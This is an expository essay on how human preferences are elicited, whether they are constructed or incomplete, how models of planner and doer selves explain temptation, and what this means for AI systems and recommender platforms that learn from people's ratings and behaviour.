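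Ghafouri and colleagues then searched two existing datasets, both using 100-point scales, for people who had rated similar material more than once. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful requests are, 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) were. One PRISM participant rated the same polite greeting and offer of help, given in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms participant gave 100 to one request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that differed mainly in its technical wording.

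The figure for PluriHarms needs some care because all 673 observations come from just seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be more harmful than the other. A gap of 15 points may be right for those four. People still disagreed with themselves a lot on the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, where 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30.

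To find out what lay behind inconsistent ratings, researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (responses that express no view), 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that was not yet settled. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the 57 per cent that were non-attitudes cannot be taken as the rate for human feedback in general. Those 25 cases amount to less than 4 per cent of the 683 similar pairs.

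The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of what a person could reasonably have a view about. They call the greeting a non-attitude because they see no plausible basis for preferring anything about it. But PRISM participants saw replies from several models side by side, and someone might have scored the greeting lower next to a warmer one and higher next to a clumsy one. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, since the reply could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. That is a sensible guess, but the scores alone cannot confirm it, because the person could have misused the scale the first time.

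Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency matters once developers combine many people's ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the participants rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent participants changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests, so the inconsistency doesn't simply average out. The new verdicts may not be better, however. Ratings between 90 and 100 can't differ by 15 points, so a test of consistency will tend to favour people who rate nearly everything as very harmful over people who draw distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves the resulting models.

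Some inconsistency may also come from asking for a single score. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM participants about how an AI should behave. Participants often distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. Someone who wants blunt criticism only when she asks for it could give two equally blunt replies very different scores while following the same rule.

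### From changing answers to no preference

Slovic drew the general lesson that people often construct their preferences during elicitation, and he asked in what sense preferences exist if different procedures order the same options differently. Someone who replies that they don't exist until the question is asked needs an argument something like this:

1. A person ranks two options one way under one method and the other way under another.
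2. If the person already had a preference between the two, every accurate method would report it.
3. Both methods are accurate.
4. So the person had no preference between the two before being asked.

The first premise is well supported for bets and for some patients' choices of care, but less so for prices that follow an arbitrary number. The second is nearly true by definition. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is easy to assume without noticing. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) point out that prices and choices should rank options in the same order if prices reflect preferences and one psychological process produces both. When the orders differ, one of these conditions may have failed even though the preference did not change.

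There is good reason to doubt the third premise for bets. People's choices among the two bets and the cash mostly agreed with one another, so pricing seems to be the faulty method. An AI that learned from Nora's prices could correct for that bias. But choices may mislead too, since choosing draws attention to some features of the options and hides others. The student in the interview also refused to disown his price, though he had every opportunity to do so.

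The third premise could be put more carefully as the claim that nothing about the person makes one method more authoritative than the other. This is plausible for some of the patients who went along with a pre-ticked box. If a woman would have accepted either box, gives no reason for accepting the one she got and feels no regret when she hears about the other, it is hard to say what would have made it true that she already preferred one. Even then, the conclusion follows only if a preference has to show up somewhere in what a person does, thinks or feels. Someone who believes a preference can exist without showing up in any of these ways can reject that assumption, but then has to explain what the preference consists in.

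People overextend the argument most when they apply it to a person's values as a whole rather than to one pair of options. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets in expected value so that a small shift in the weight given to odds or payoffs could change which bet a person preferred. Nobody would expect the same students to reverse their preference between the safe bet and a one-in-three chance of 5 dollars. (Whether a person's values might consist of only the rankings that stay the same however the question is asked is a matter for the theory of interpretation.) Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that "in a lot of domains the preference does not exist before the question", but people in their data rated equivalent requests within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time.

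People also construct preferences out of something that already exists. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves wrote in 1972 that the strain of combining different kinds of information leads people to judgments that "do an injustice to" their "underlying system of values". A judgment could not do that if it created the values. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to their earlier level, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They infer that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand without committing themselves to those preferences in later decisions. The return to an earlier level also suggests that the construction was temporary and that something more lasting lay beneath it.

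Suppose Nora would choose a free Thursday evening over a late shift with a bonus but, when asked to price the evening, names a sum lower than the bonus. Both answers show that she gives weight to money and to time at home, so her assistant shouldn't conclude that she cares about neither. She may have no settled ranking of the two, and whichever question the assistant asks will help decide which she favours. It could ask her both questions and tell her that the answers conflict. If she then settles on one, the assistant would be wise to treat that as her decision about this Thursday and ask again before filling in the rota for the rest of the year.

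## Indeterminacy: when a person has no ranking of two options

Nora's conflicting answers about her Thursday evening could mean several things. If she is *indifferent*, she values the evening and the bonus equally. If she is *ignorant of her own preference*, she ranks one above the other but cannot tell which. If she has *no ranking*, she does not prefer either one and does not value them equally. In any of these cases, she might let her sister decide.

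### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. Suppose the law firm now adds £500 to an already large salary. If she had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra money would have tipped the balance, as a gram tips a level pair of scales. But she is as torn as before. Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* states it for the value of the options, and for one person's preferences it runs:

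1. She prefers neither law nor music.
2. She prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one.
3. She does not prefer the better-paid legal career to music.
4. If she were indifferent between law and music, she would prefer the better-paid legal career to music.
5. So she is not indifferent between law and music.

The test works only if she cares about the improvement. It also cannot distinguish having no ranking from not knowing what her ranking is. Suppose she does rank the careers but doesn't know which ranks higher, because music could be worth anything from ten units less to her than law to ten units more. Improving one career by one unit would leave her almost as unsure.

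Some people try to find out which of two options they prefer by tossing a coin and seeing whether the result disappoints them. If someone choosing between law and music is disappointed when the coin lands on law, and would have been relieved by music, she probably preferred music already. But disappointment alone is a poor sign of preference, because a person can also feel it after getting the option she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate may still feel that nothing replaces the chocolate.

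### What the argument establishes

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Others reply that either one is better or they are equally good, but we don't know which. That reply is easier to accept for careers, which may turn out well or badly in ways nobody can foresee, than for a person's preferences. If a year in an orchestra left her certain that she wanted music, she might have discovered a preference she already had or acquired a new one.

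John Broome attributes the lack of a ranking to vagueness. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs won't settle it. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument depends on the principle, roughly, that if it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music, then law is better. Critics have produced many counterexamples to this principle, so it is safer to treat vagueness as one possible explanation for the lack of a ranking than as proof that incomparability never occurs.

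Chang thinks that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative. But Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, and a chain of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, connects that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang argues that if one sculptor in the chain is comparable with Mozart, the small step to the next can't make that next sculptor incomparable with him. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and calls them "on a par".

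Parity concerns how good things are, which may differ from how a person ranks them. Wlodek Rabinowicz calls two things on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. On his definition, a woman can definitely prefer music to law even if the two are on a par. Johan Gustafsson objects that Chang's argument, if it works at all, should also apply to preferences. Even if Rabinowicz is right, parity would explain why a person without a ranking has not made a mistake.

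Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), located the problem in the person, who may not have resolved how much each of her values should count and may have to act before she does. Suppose a career in law scores 10 for security and 0 for artistry, a career in music scores 0 and 10, and a job managing an orchestra's contracts scores 4 on both. If security gets weight w and artistry 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever the weight, either law or music scores at least 5, so the contracts job is never best. Levi would exclude it, because he permits only options that are best on some weighting the person has not ruled out. A rule that excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it on every weighting would allow the job.

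Keeping the scores separate also preserves the preference for the slightly better-paid legal career. A legal career that scores 10.1 and 0 beats one that scores 10 and 0, but it still doesn't beat music on both scores or lose to it on both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list such multi-part utilities, along with utilities that are ranges of numbers, as alternatives to the single score that many AI systems assign to an option. Ranges would work less well here if one option counts as better only when its whole range is higher, because the ranges for the two legal careers would overlap and the system would fail to register even the preference for more pay.

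### Letting people decline to choose

Most experiments force people to choose, so a missing ranking can show up only as inconsistency. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say that they were indifferent between two gambles or that they did not know which they preferred. One gamble paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the answers and paid them according to what the estimate predicted for a question they never saw. Skipped questions were left out of the estimate, which gave people a reason to answer only when they had a preference.

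In Nielsen and Rigotti's main sample, 39 per cent of people said at least once that they could not rank two gambles, but they said so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76 per cent said so at least once. Uncertainty about the odds explained little of this. Of the people who were sure of their estimate of the odds, 36 per cent said they could not rank a pair, against 43 per cent of those who were unsure. The overall share stayed the same when the researchers told people the odds.

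When the same people had to choose, circular choices became far more common. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 95 per cent of people reversed at least one strict preference between the two rounds, which they interpret as a sign that people lacked some rankings without reporting it. Over many questions, however, nearly anyone could reverse a preference through an occasional slip. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices with valuations in two sets of experiments, one of which pools 323 earlier ones. Stable preferences with some noise could fit 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments, even though people's choices often looked inconsistent with their own stated valuations. People reversed themselves most on the questions where others had said they could not rank the gambles, which is stronger evidence of missing rankings than the 95 per cent figure.

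Some experimenters charge people for putting off a decision. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes a design in which people could answer "I'm not choosing now" to any of 75 choices between lotteries. If the computer later picked that question for payment, they had to choose then and lost half a pound or half a euro. An indifferent person has no reason to risk the fee. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that, for most people who deferred, a consistent but incomplete ranking explained their behaviour better than a complete one. Still, someone who thinks she has a preference but needs time to work it out might also pay to wait.

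True indifference is common too, at least for small purchases. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick as many pairs of gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus. After he set aside up to 15 choices per person as mistakes, a complete ranking fitted the choices of 100 people reasonably well, and 83 per cent of those rankings contained at least one tie. But people had no way to say that they could not rank two options, so some of the ties may have been options they could not rank.

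Moral choices seem to produce more indecision. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people kidney choices like those in Boerstler and colleagues' study, but let them flip a coin instead of choosing. They chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, or 30 per cent. In a larger study, 106 of 132 people chose it at least once in 40 comparisons.

However, people sometimes flip a coin even when they rank one option above the other. Another 60 people answered the first set of questions without the coin. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, those who flipped the coin would have chosen the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time if forced to choose, so they were not evenly balanced between the two. When the only difference was that one patient had three drinks a week and the other had four, people forced to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter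 drinker, but most flipped the coin when they could. Those who flipped it may have thought it unfair to let one drink decide who got a kidney, or may not have wanted the responsibility.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each with authority of its own. They add up the evidence for each option separately:

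Evidence for A = Σ wⱼ × max(0, uⱼ(A) − uⱼ(B))

Evidence for B = Σ wⱼ × max(0, uⱼ(B) − uⱼ(A))

Here uⱼ measures how well an option serves priority j, and wⱼ is the weight of that priority. Someone who must choose whether a runaway trolley spares her mother or a thousand strangers has strong evidence for each option. If she must choose whether it spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag, she has almost no evidence for either. A standard model subtracts one option's weighted total from the other's and may get roughly zero in both cases, in which case it can't distinguish the agonizing choice from the trivial one.

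Flanigan and Si also examined 20 interviews in which people talked through three kidney choices each. In 18 of them, they found signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or calling the choice hard. But they also counted hedging and self-correction, and people do both when they have a ranking but are unsure of it.

A question about two options can also miss a person's definite view about the overall policy. Someone who wants benefits shared equally between a relative and a stranger may have no view on who should get the next one until she knows who got the last. If she also slightly favours her relative, her answers to isolated questions will show only the favouritism, and an AI system that learned from them would give the relative everything. Such information can be lost even when answers are not forced. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found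 that language models released in 2024 and 2025 rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin flip. Fine-tuning on human answers only partly corrected this.

### Sartre's student

A person without a ranking may still have to act. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother, estranged from his father, lived only for him. Staying would certainly help her, while leaving might help a whole nation or might only get him held in a Spanish camp or given a desk job. If a neighbour had promised to look in on his mother once a month, he would presumably have been just as torn, so he was not indifferent between the two options.

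The student thought of trusting his feelings and staying if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre replied that the student could know he loved her that much only by staying. Sartre meant that what a person does helps to form the feeling, which is a stronger claim than that the ranking already exists and only conduct reveals it.

Charles Taylor objected that the student's choice cannot create the claims his mother and his country have on him. The student is torn because he already thinks that both claims exist. If he could create them by choosing, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one of them void. At most, his choice could create a ranking of things he already valued.

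If Sartre's student stayed with his mother and was glad afterwards, that would not prove he had discovered a ranking, since years of looking after her might deepen his devotion. His behaviour before choosing is better evidence. If he had spent months finding excuses not to arrange his passage to England, staying would look like the discovery of a preference he already had. Sartre mentions no such behaviour, so it seems better to read the choice as creating the preference, though Sartre tells us very little about the student.

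In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Chang argues that when the reasons a person already has do not settle a choice, the person can create a new reason for one option by putting their will behind it. On her view, once the student commits himself to his mother, he has more reason to stay than to go, though he did not before. Commitment has this power only when other reasons leave the choice unsettled, so nobody can justify a cruel or foolish act simply by committing to it.

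Commitment would also protect people from a kind of money pump. Someone with no ranking of law and music might swap a musical career for a legal one, swap that for a musical career slightly worse than the first, and then pay to get the first one back. Committing herself to music would have given her a reason to refuse the first swap. But a person who can create a reason by an act of will can presumably cancel it the same way, and the student might do so as soon as he wishes he were in England. Broome accepts that decisions sometimes create value but doubts that they always do.

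### Ambivalence

After deciding to stay, the student may still be ambivalent, drawn to the life he gave up and convinced that it was worth living. People can be torn between two things and still know which matters more to them, so ambivalence does not imply that a ranking is missing. Harry Frankfurt, who thought that people make some desires their own by identifying with them, called ambivalence a disease of the will in *The Faintest Passion* (1992). He thought the cure was wholeheartedness, in which a person may still have contrary desires but has no doubt about which of them he sides with.

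His diagnosis fits a student who sets out for England, turns back at the Spanish border, lives resentfully with his mother for a month and then sets out again, and so helps neither her nor the Free French.

It suits Nora less well. She could end her conflict over when to leave work by caring less about her patients or her children, but she would be a worse nurse or a worse mother. Amélie Rorty's *A Plea for Ambivalence* (2010) defends ambivalence when both sides of a conflict have merit, partly because it can push people to look for an arrangement that serves both. Nora might, for example, press the ward for overlapping shifts so that handovers finish by six. Patricia Marino argued in 2011 that valuing things that could never go together need not be worse than valuing things that merely happen to clash. The father with two school plays on one evening is not defective for loving both children.

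Frankfurt could reply that Nora needs only to rank her two concerns, without giving either up. But she may not need to rank them. She can keep to a rule of going home at six except in emergencies without believing that her children matter more than her patients. The wavering student's trouble was that he could not keep to a plan, not that he valued both his mother and his country. If Nora were also ambivalent about her rule, and dropped it whenever a patient asked her to stay, she would be in much the same position as the student at the border.

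## Multiple selves: the planner and the doer

On Sunday Nora resolves to close the video app at eleven. On Thursday she is still watching at midnight, and on Friday morning she makes the same resolution again. Her values have not lastingly changed, since she learned nothing on Thursday about how much sleep is worth and is back to her old view by breakfast. She also has a clear ranking, because at most hours she can say without hesitation that she would rather sleep. Since the 1950s some economists have explained such cases by dividing the person into several selves.

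### Plans that will not be kept

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who plans the best use of a fixed stock of goods over the coming years, with no uncertainty. Whether she will still want to follow the plan later depends on how she discounts, meaning how the weight she gives an enjoyment falls the further off it is.

Suppose a person halves the weight she gives an enjoyment for each day it is delayed. She prefers 10 units of enjoyment today to 15 tomorrow, because the 15 count for only 7.5. If both are a week further off, both weights are halved seven more times, so she still prefers the 10. She is extremely impatient, but she will keep to her plans. Strotz proved that, in his model, people are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate, as she does.

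He suspected that most people instead give special weight to whatever is immediate. Economists now usually write this as the quasi-hyperbolic formula, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is enjoyment now, which has a weight of 1, and enjoyment after t periods has a weight of βδᵗ. The term δ captures ordinary patience, and a β below 1 captures present bias, the extra weight given to what happens now. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, 10 units of enjoyment today outweigh 15 tomorrow (10 against 7.5). Viewed a week in advance, both are in the future and are halved, so the 15 wins (7.5 against 5). The person therefore plans to wait for the 15 but takes the 10 when the day comes.

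Strotz uses the word "spendthrifts" for people who don't foresee this. Those who do foresee it can *precommit*, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz did this when he took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine and gave up the interest. They can instead plan consistently, by considering only plans they will carry out. If Nora knows that twenty minutes of videos always become fifty, she may decide not to open the app, although twenty minutes would have suited her best.

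Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining and nuclear strategy, studied the tactics of this struggle in essays on what he called self-command. People put the alarm clock across the room so that they have to get up to silence it, treating their sleepy selves much as they would an opponent. Strotz went further and described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He likened them to brothers who share an estate. The eldest decides how to divide the income, but he will die within the year, and the next brother will then divide it to suit himself.

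### A planner with many doers

Strotz's theory doesn't explain why anyone should side with the earlier self. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) describes a man who at three in the afternoon would prefer fish for dinner but at dinner time always prefers meat. If he shops at three, the fact that he will later want meat is no reason to buy fish. Another man orders too much whenever he sits hungry in a restaurant and smells the kitchen. He is better off phoning in his order at three, because he considers the evening order a mistake. Precommitment makes sense only for someone who thinks the earlier preference is the right one.

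Shefrin and Thaler therefore added a *planner* who lasts through every period. In their model, a person consists of this planner and a separate *doer* for each period. The doer in period t cares only about Zₜ(cₜ), the satisfaction from what the person consumes in that period. The planner cares about V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), which depends on the satisfaction of every doer. But the doers control the spending, and the first doer, if left alone, would borrow against all of the person's future income and spend it at once.

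The planner can prevent this by imposing rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what the doers enjoy, for instance through guilt. But guilt also spoils the spending that the planner approves of. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires someone to judge loan applications. The employee may be just as skilled but doesn't keep the profits, so the owner restricts him with rules that she would not need herself. Similar rules might explain why many students turned down subsidized loans at 3 per cent, even though they could have put the money in a savings account at a profit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted the planner-doer model among Thaler's main contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics.

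Strotz's selves disagree only across time, whereas a planner and a doer can disagree at the same moment, which fits what people report about temptation. At ten past midnight, for example, Nora may want to watch the next clip and also wish she would stop.

### One self or several

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) models the conflict between planner and doer as a game. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, who enjoy the same things but care only about the present. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, but doing so reduces the person's enjoyment.

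Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), described much the same behaviour without a second self. Their person has one preference, which ranks menus of options as well as single options:

Value of a menu = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maximums are taken over every option on the menu. The term u measures how good an option is by the person's own standards, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose that for Nora at bedtime, sleep has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and another hour of videos has a u of 4 and a v of 5. With her phone locked in a drawer, the evening is worth 10. With the phone beside her, she compares 10 + 0 with 4 + 5 and goes to sleep, but the evening is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, because the effort of resisting takes away 5. If the videos' v rises to 8, she watches them, because 4 + 8 is more than 10 + 0, and the evening is worth 12 − 8 = 4.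 In either case she would rather lock the phone away, and her preference never changes.

The basic version of Fudenberg and Levine's game satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. If v is the appetite of a short-run self and 5 is the effort of restraining it, the calculation is the same. The quasi-hyperbolic formula differs on one point. If Nora knew she would go to sleep anyway, locking up the phone would gain her nothing under that formula, but under Gul and Pesendorfer's it would spare her the effort of resisting. However, a planner who has to use guilt would also give something up to avoid that effort, so even this test doesn't show whether Nora has one self or two.

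In *Picoeconomics* (1992), the psychiatrist George Ainslie described a person as having no permanent planner, only a succession of motives that bargain with one another like traders who expect to meet again. Tonight's dominant motive may hold back because giving in would make later motives likely to give in too. Shefrin and Thaler describe this as a private bet in which one lapse puts the whole routine at risk. Ainslie uses a smoother discount curve, but the idea also works with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In a single choice, the person prefers 10 now to 15 tomorrow, which is worth only 7.5. If the person believes tonight's choice will also settle the next two, taking the smaller reward each time is worth 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, while waiting is worth 7.5 × 3 = 22.5.

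Present bias may not require a weakness. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a forward-looking person should care about her well-being on future days, not just her enjoyment on them, and that anyone who does so will be inconsistent over time. Suppose Nora gives today's enjoyment a weight of 1, tomorrow's well-being 1/2, the next day's well-being 1/4, the day after that 1/8, and so on. Her well-being on each of those days depends on later days in the same way. Enjoyment two days away then counts directly at 1/4 and again through tomorrow's well-being at 1/2 × 1/2, for a total of 1/2. Enjoyment on every other future day also has a total weight of 1/2. These are the weights of a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, though it would be odd to describe Nora as a planner losing to a doer.

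Shefrin (2025) maintains that the evidence favours the behavioural approach, with its two systems, over the game-theoretic one as an account of how people actually decide. He is defending a model he helped to build, but he may be right about the psychology. Two systems still need not mean two sets of values. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, Nora at lunch and Nora at midnight agree on how much an hour's sleep or an hour of videos is worth, and differ only in which hour counts as now. Shefrin and Thaler's doers differ from the planner much more, since they care about nothing beyond the moment. But on Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing, a creature that only wants has no values at all, so the planner's values would be the only ones in the person. For Nora to have two sets, her midnight self would have to think the next clip worth the lost sleep. (Whether acting against one's own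 judgment reveals such a view is a question about weakness of will.)

Brain scans seemed to offer a more direct way to count selves. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) scanned people as they chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. Some regions associated with reward were more active when one of the certificates was available that day, while parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. They proposed that the first group of regions corresponds to β and the second to δ.

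Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value during Intertemporal Choice*, offered people a choice between 20 dollars immediately and a larger sum later. Since the immediate offer never varied, a brain region that responded only to the value of immediate rewards should have responded the same way throughout. But activity in several of the disputed regions rose and fell with how much the person valued the delayed sum, as estimated from their choices. This result counts against the idea that the brain values immediate and delayed rewards separately. It does not show that a person's preferences are consistent, because preferences based on a single valuation can still reverse as the date of a reward approaches.

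### Do people want to be bound?

If people foresee their own reversals, some of them should be willing to restrict their future choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a random 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a chosen date or balance. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so its main appeal was the restriction. Of those offered the account, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were more likely to accept, and men showed a similar but statistically insignificant pattern. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account than in the control group, though this came to only about 8 dollars a person.

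*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial in which smokers could pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test. Anyone who failed lost the money to charity. Eleven per cent of those offered the contract signed up. Smokers offered it, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the effect lasted in surprise tests at twelve months. According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, 66 per cent of those who signed up failed to quit. The third who succeeded were just under 4 per cent of all smokers offered the contract, so an effect of 3 points suggests that most of them would not have quit otherwise. Some clients also had frequent visits from a deposit collector, and the trial could not separate the effect of the visits from the effect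 of the money.

A person may sign a commitment contract for reasons unrelated to self-control. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between 80 dollars with no conditions and 80 dollars only if they came often enough in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the main reason to want it is the pressure it creates. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64 per cent chose the conditional offer, compared with 49 per cent for 12 visits and 32 per cent for 16. The study also offered 80 dollars for coming *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent chose that.

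In a later version, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. A planner trying to control a lazy doer has no use for the second contract. The researchers found that neither confusion between the two offers nor inattention explained the result. They think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, and mention social pressure as another possible influence. They estimated that the people who took contracts did not have larger self-control problems. When the researchers told members that people at this gym tend to overestimate their attendance, fewer wanted a contract to go more often.

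Carrera and colleagues nonetheless infer that the members wanted to change their future behaviour and partly understood why they would need to. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about eight dollars. On average, members valued such payments more highly, as if each additional visit the payments produced were worth an extra 1.78 to 3 dollars to them. The researchers estimate that the average β was 0.55, that people acted as if they believed it was 0.84, and that each visit had a long-run benefit of 9.66 dollars.

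Suppose the effort of going to the gym is as bad for a member as losing 7 dollars. A week ahead, she wants to go because the benefit is worth 9.66 dollars to her. She also expects to go, because she thinks the benefit will still feel like 8.11 dollars (0.84 × 9.66) on the day. When the day comes, it feels like 5.31 dollars (0.55 × 9.66), so she stays at home.

### Whose welfare counts

To say whether a contract helped this woman, someone has to decide which of her preferences to count. Many economists use the *long-run criterion*, which sets β to 1 and so gives the present no special weight. By this standard, Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts for more exercise lost an average of $8 to $19 each. Many missed the target and forfeited their money, and others put off going and crammed in too many visits at the end.

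One argument for the criterion is that people hold the long-run view most of the time. Someone who will choose between 10 on Saturday and 15 on Sunday prefers the 15 every day that week until Saturday. But counting days includes the preferences of selves who have nothing to give up yet, and Strotz's brothers would be unlikely to agree to settle the estate that way.

A better argument is based on fairness across different times. Shefrin and Thaler's planner considers every doer's satisfaction, including tonight's, while each doer ignores the others. At lunchtime, Nora already takes the pleasure of the videos into account, and if she thinks ten minutes of them are worth having, she can include them in her plan.

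A planner can be fair in this sense and still plan badly. Shefrin and Thaler note that one way to restrain a doer is to treat saving as good in itself, and a person who does that too well may never spend the money. Kivetz and Keinan (2006) found in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people's regret at choosing work over pleasure grew over time. If regret is a sign that the doer was wrong, this regret should also count against the planner.

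The planner can also misjudge the doer. In a savings experiment reported in *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose a great deal, but 55 per cent of participants defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low to hold them to the plan.

Schelling raised a harder case, a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth and then, in labour, begs for it. She makes the earlier request calmly and with the whole experience in mind, as a planner should. But if this is her first child, she makes it without knowing what the pain is like. In labour she knows, though she may be unable to think about anything else. Either present bias or learning could explain her change of mind, and the long-run criterion supports her earlier request only if the cause is present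 bias.

For the same reason, the long-run criterion gives no automatic authority to Nora's living will. She wrote it to bind a later self, as Odysseus had his sailors bind him. But when she contradicted it last Sunday, she was thinking years ahead and faced no temptation. The criterion favours a preference that gives proper weight to all times, and a preference doesn't do that just because it came earlier.

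Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they themselves choose, has no meaning for choices over time, because it leaves open which of a person's successive selves is sovereign. He still suggested letting people bind themselves, as long as the restriction began a couple of years later, so that no immediate pleasure could distort the decision. Shefrin and Thaler replied that this was good sense but did not follow from his model. Strotz himself judged that people are too impatient about the near future, and the policy works only if the person agrees.

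### A platform with divided users

The designer of a recommender system makes this decision about welfare for millions of people, usually with only their behaviour to go on. In the model of an impulsive and a forward-looking self by Kleinberg and colleagues, even a platform that wants nothing except its users' benefit can harm them. The forward-looking self wants to go on after each item with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self. If v is the average value of an item that the user still wants, and W is the value of what she could be doing instead, then

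Expected benefit of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. If nothing hooks Nora's impulsive self, she watches five clips on average and gains 5. If the platform raises p to 0.8, she watches nine and gains 1. If p is five-sixths, she watches ten and gains nothing. If p rises further, she does better to stay away, so the platform sees her visits grow longer until she suddenly quits. If the platform had instead kept p at zero and raised q to 0.9 by finding better clips, she would also have watched ten on average, but gained 10.

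Clips that are harder to stop watching may also be more worth watching, and up to a point the user can gain from both qualities. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore do not conclude that platforms should remove all such clips. They propose collecting a little more data to find out whether this is true of a given platform's content.

One source of such data is what users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm chose, ranking tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

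Users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the user's political opponents. The gap between engagement and stated preference was therefore modest and mainly in politics, at least among these users, who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

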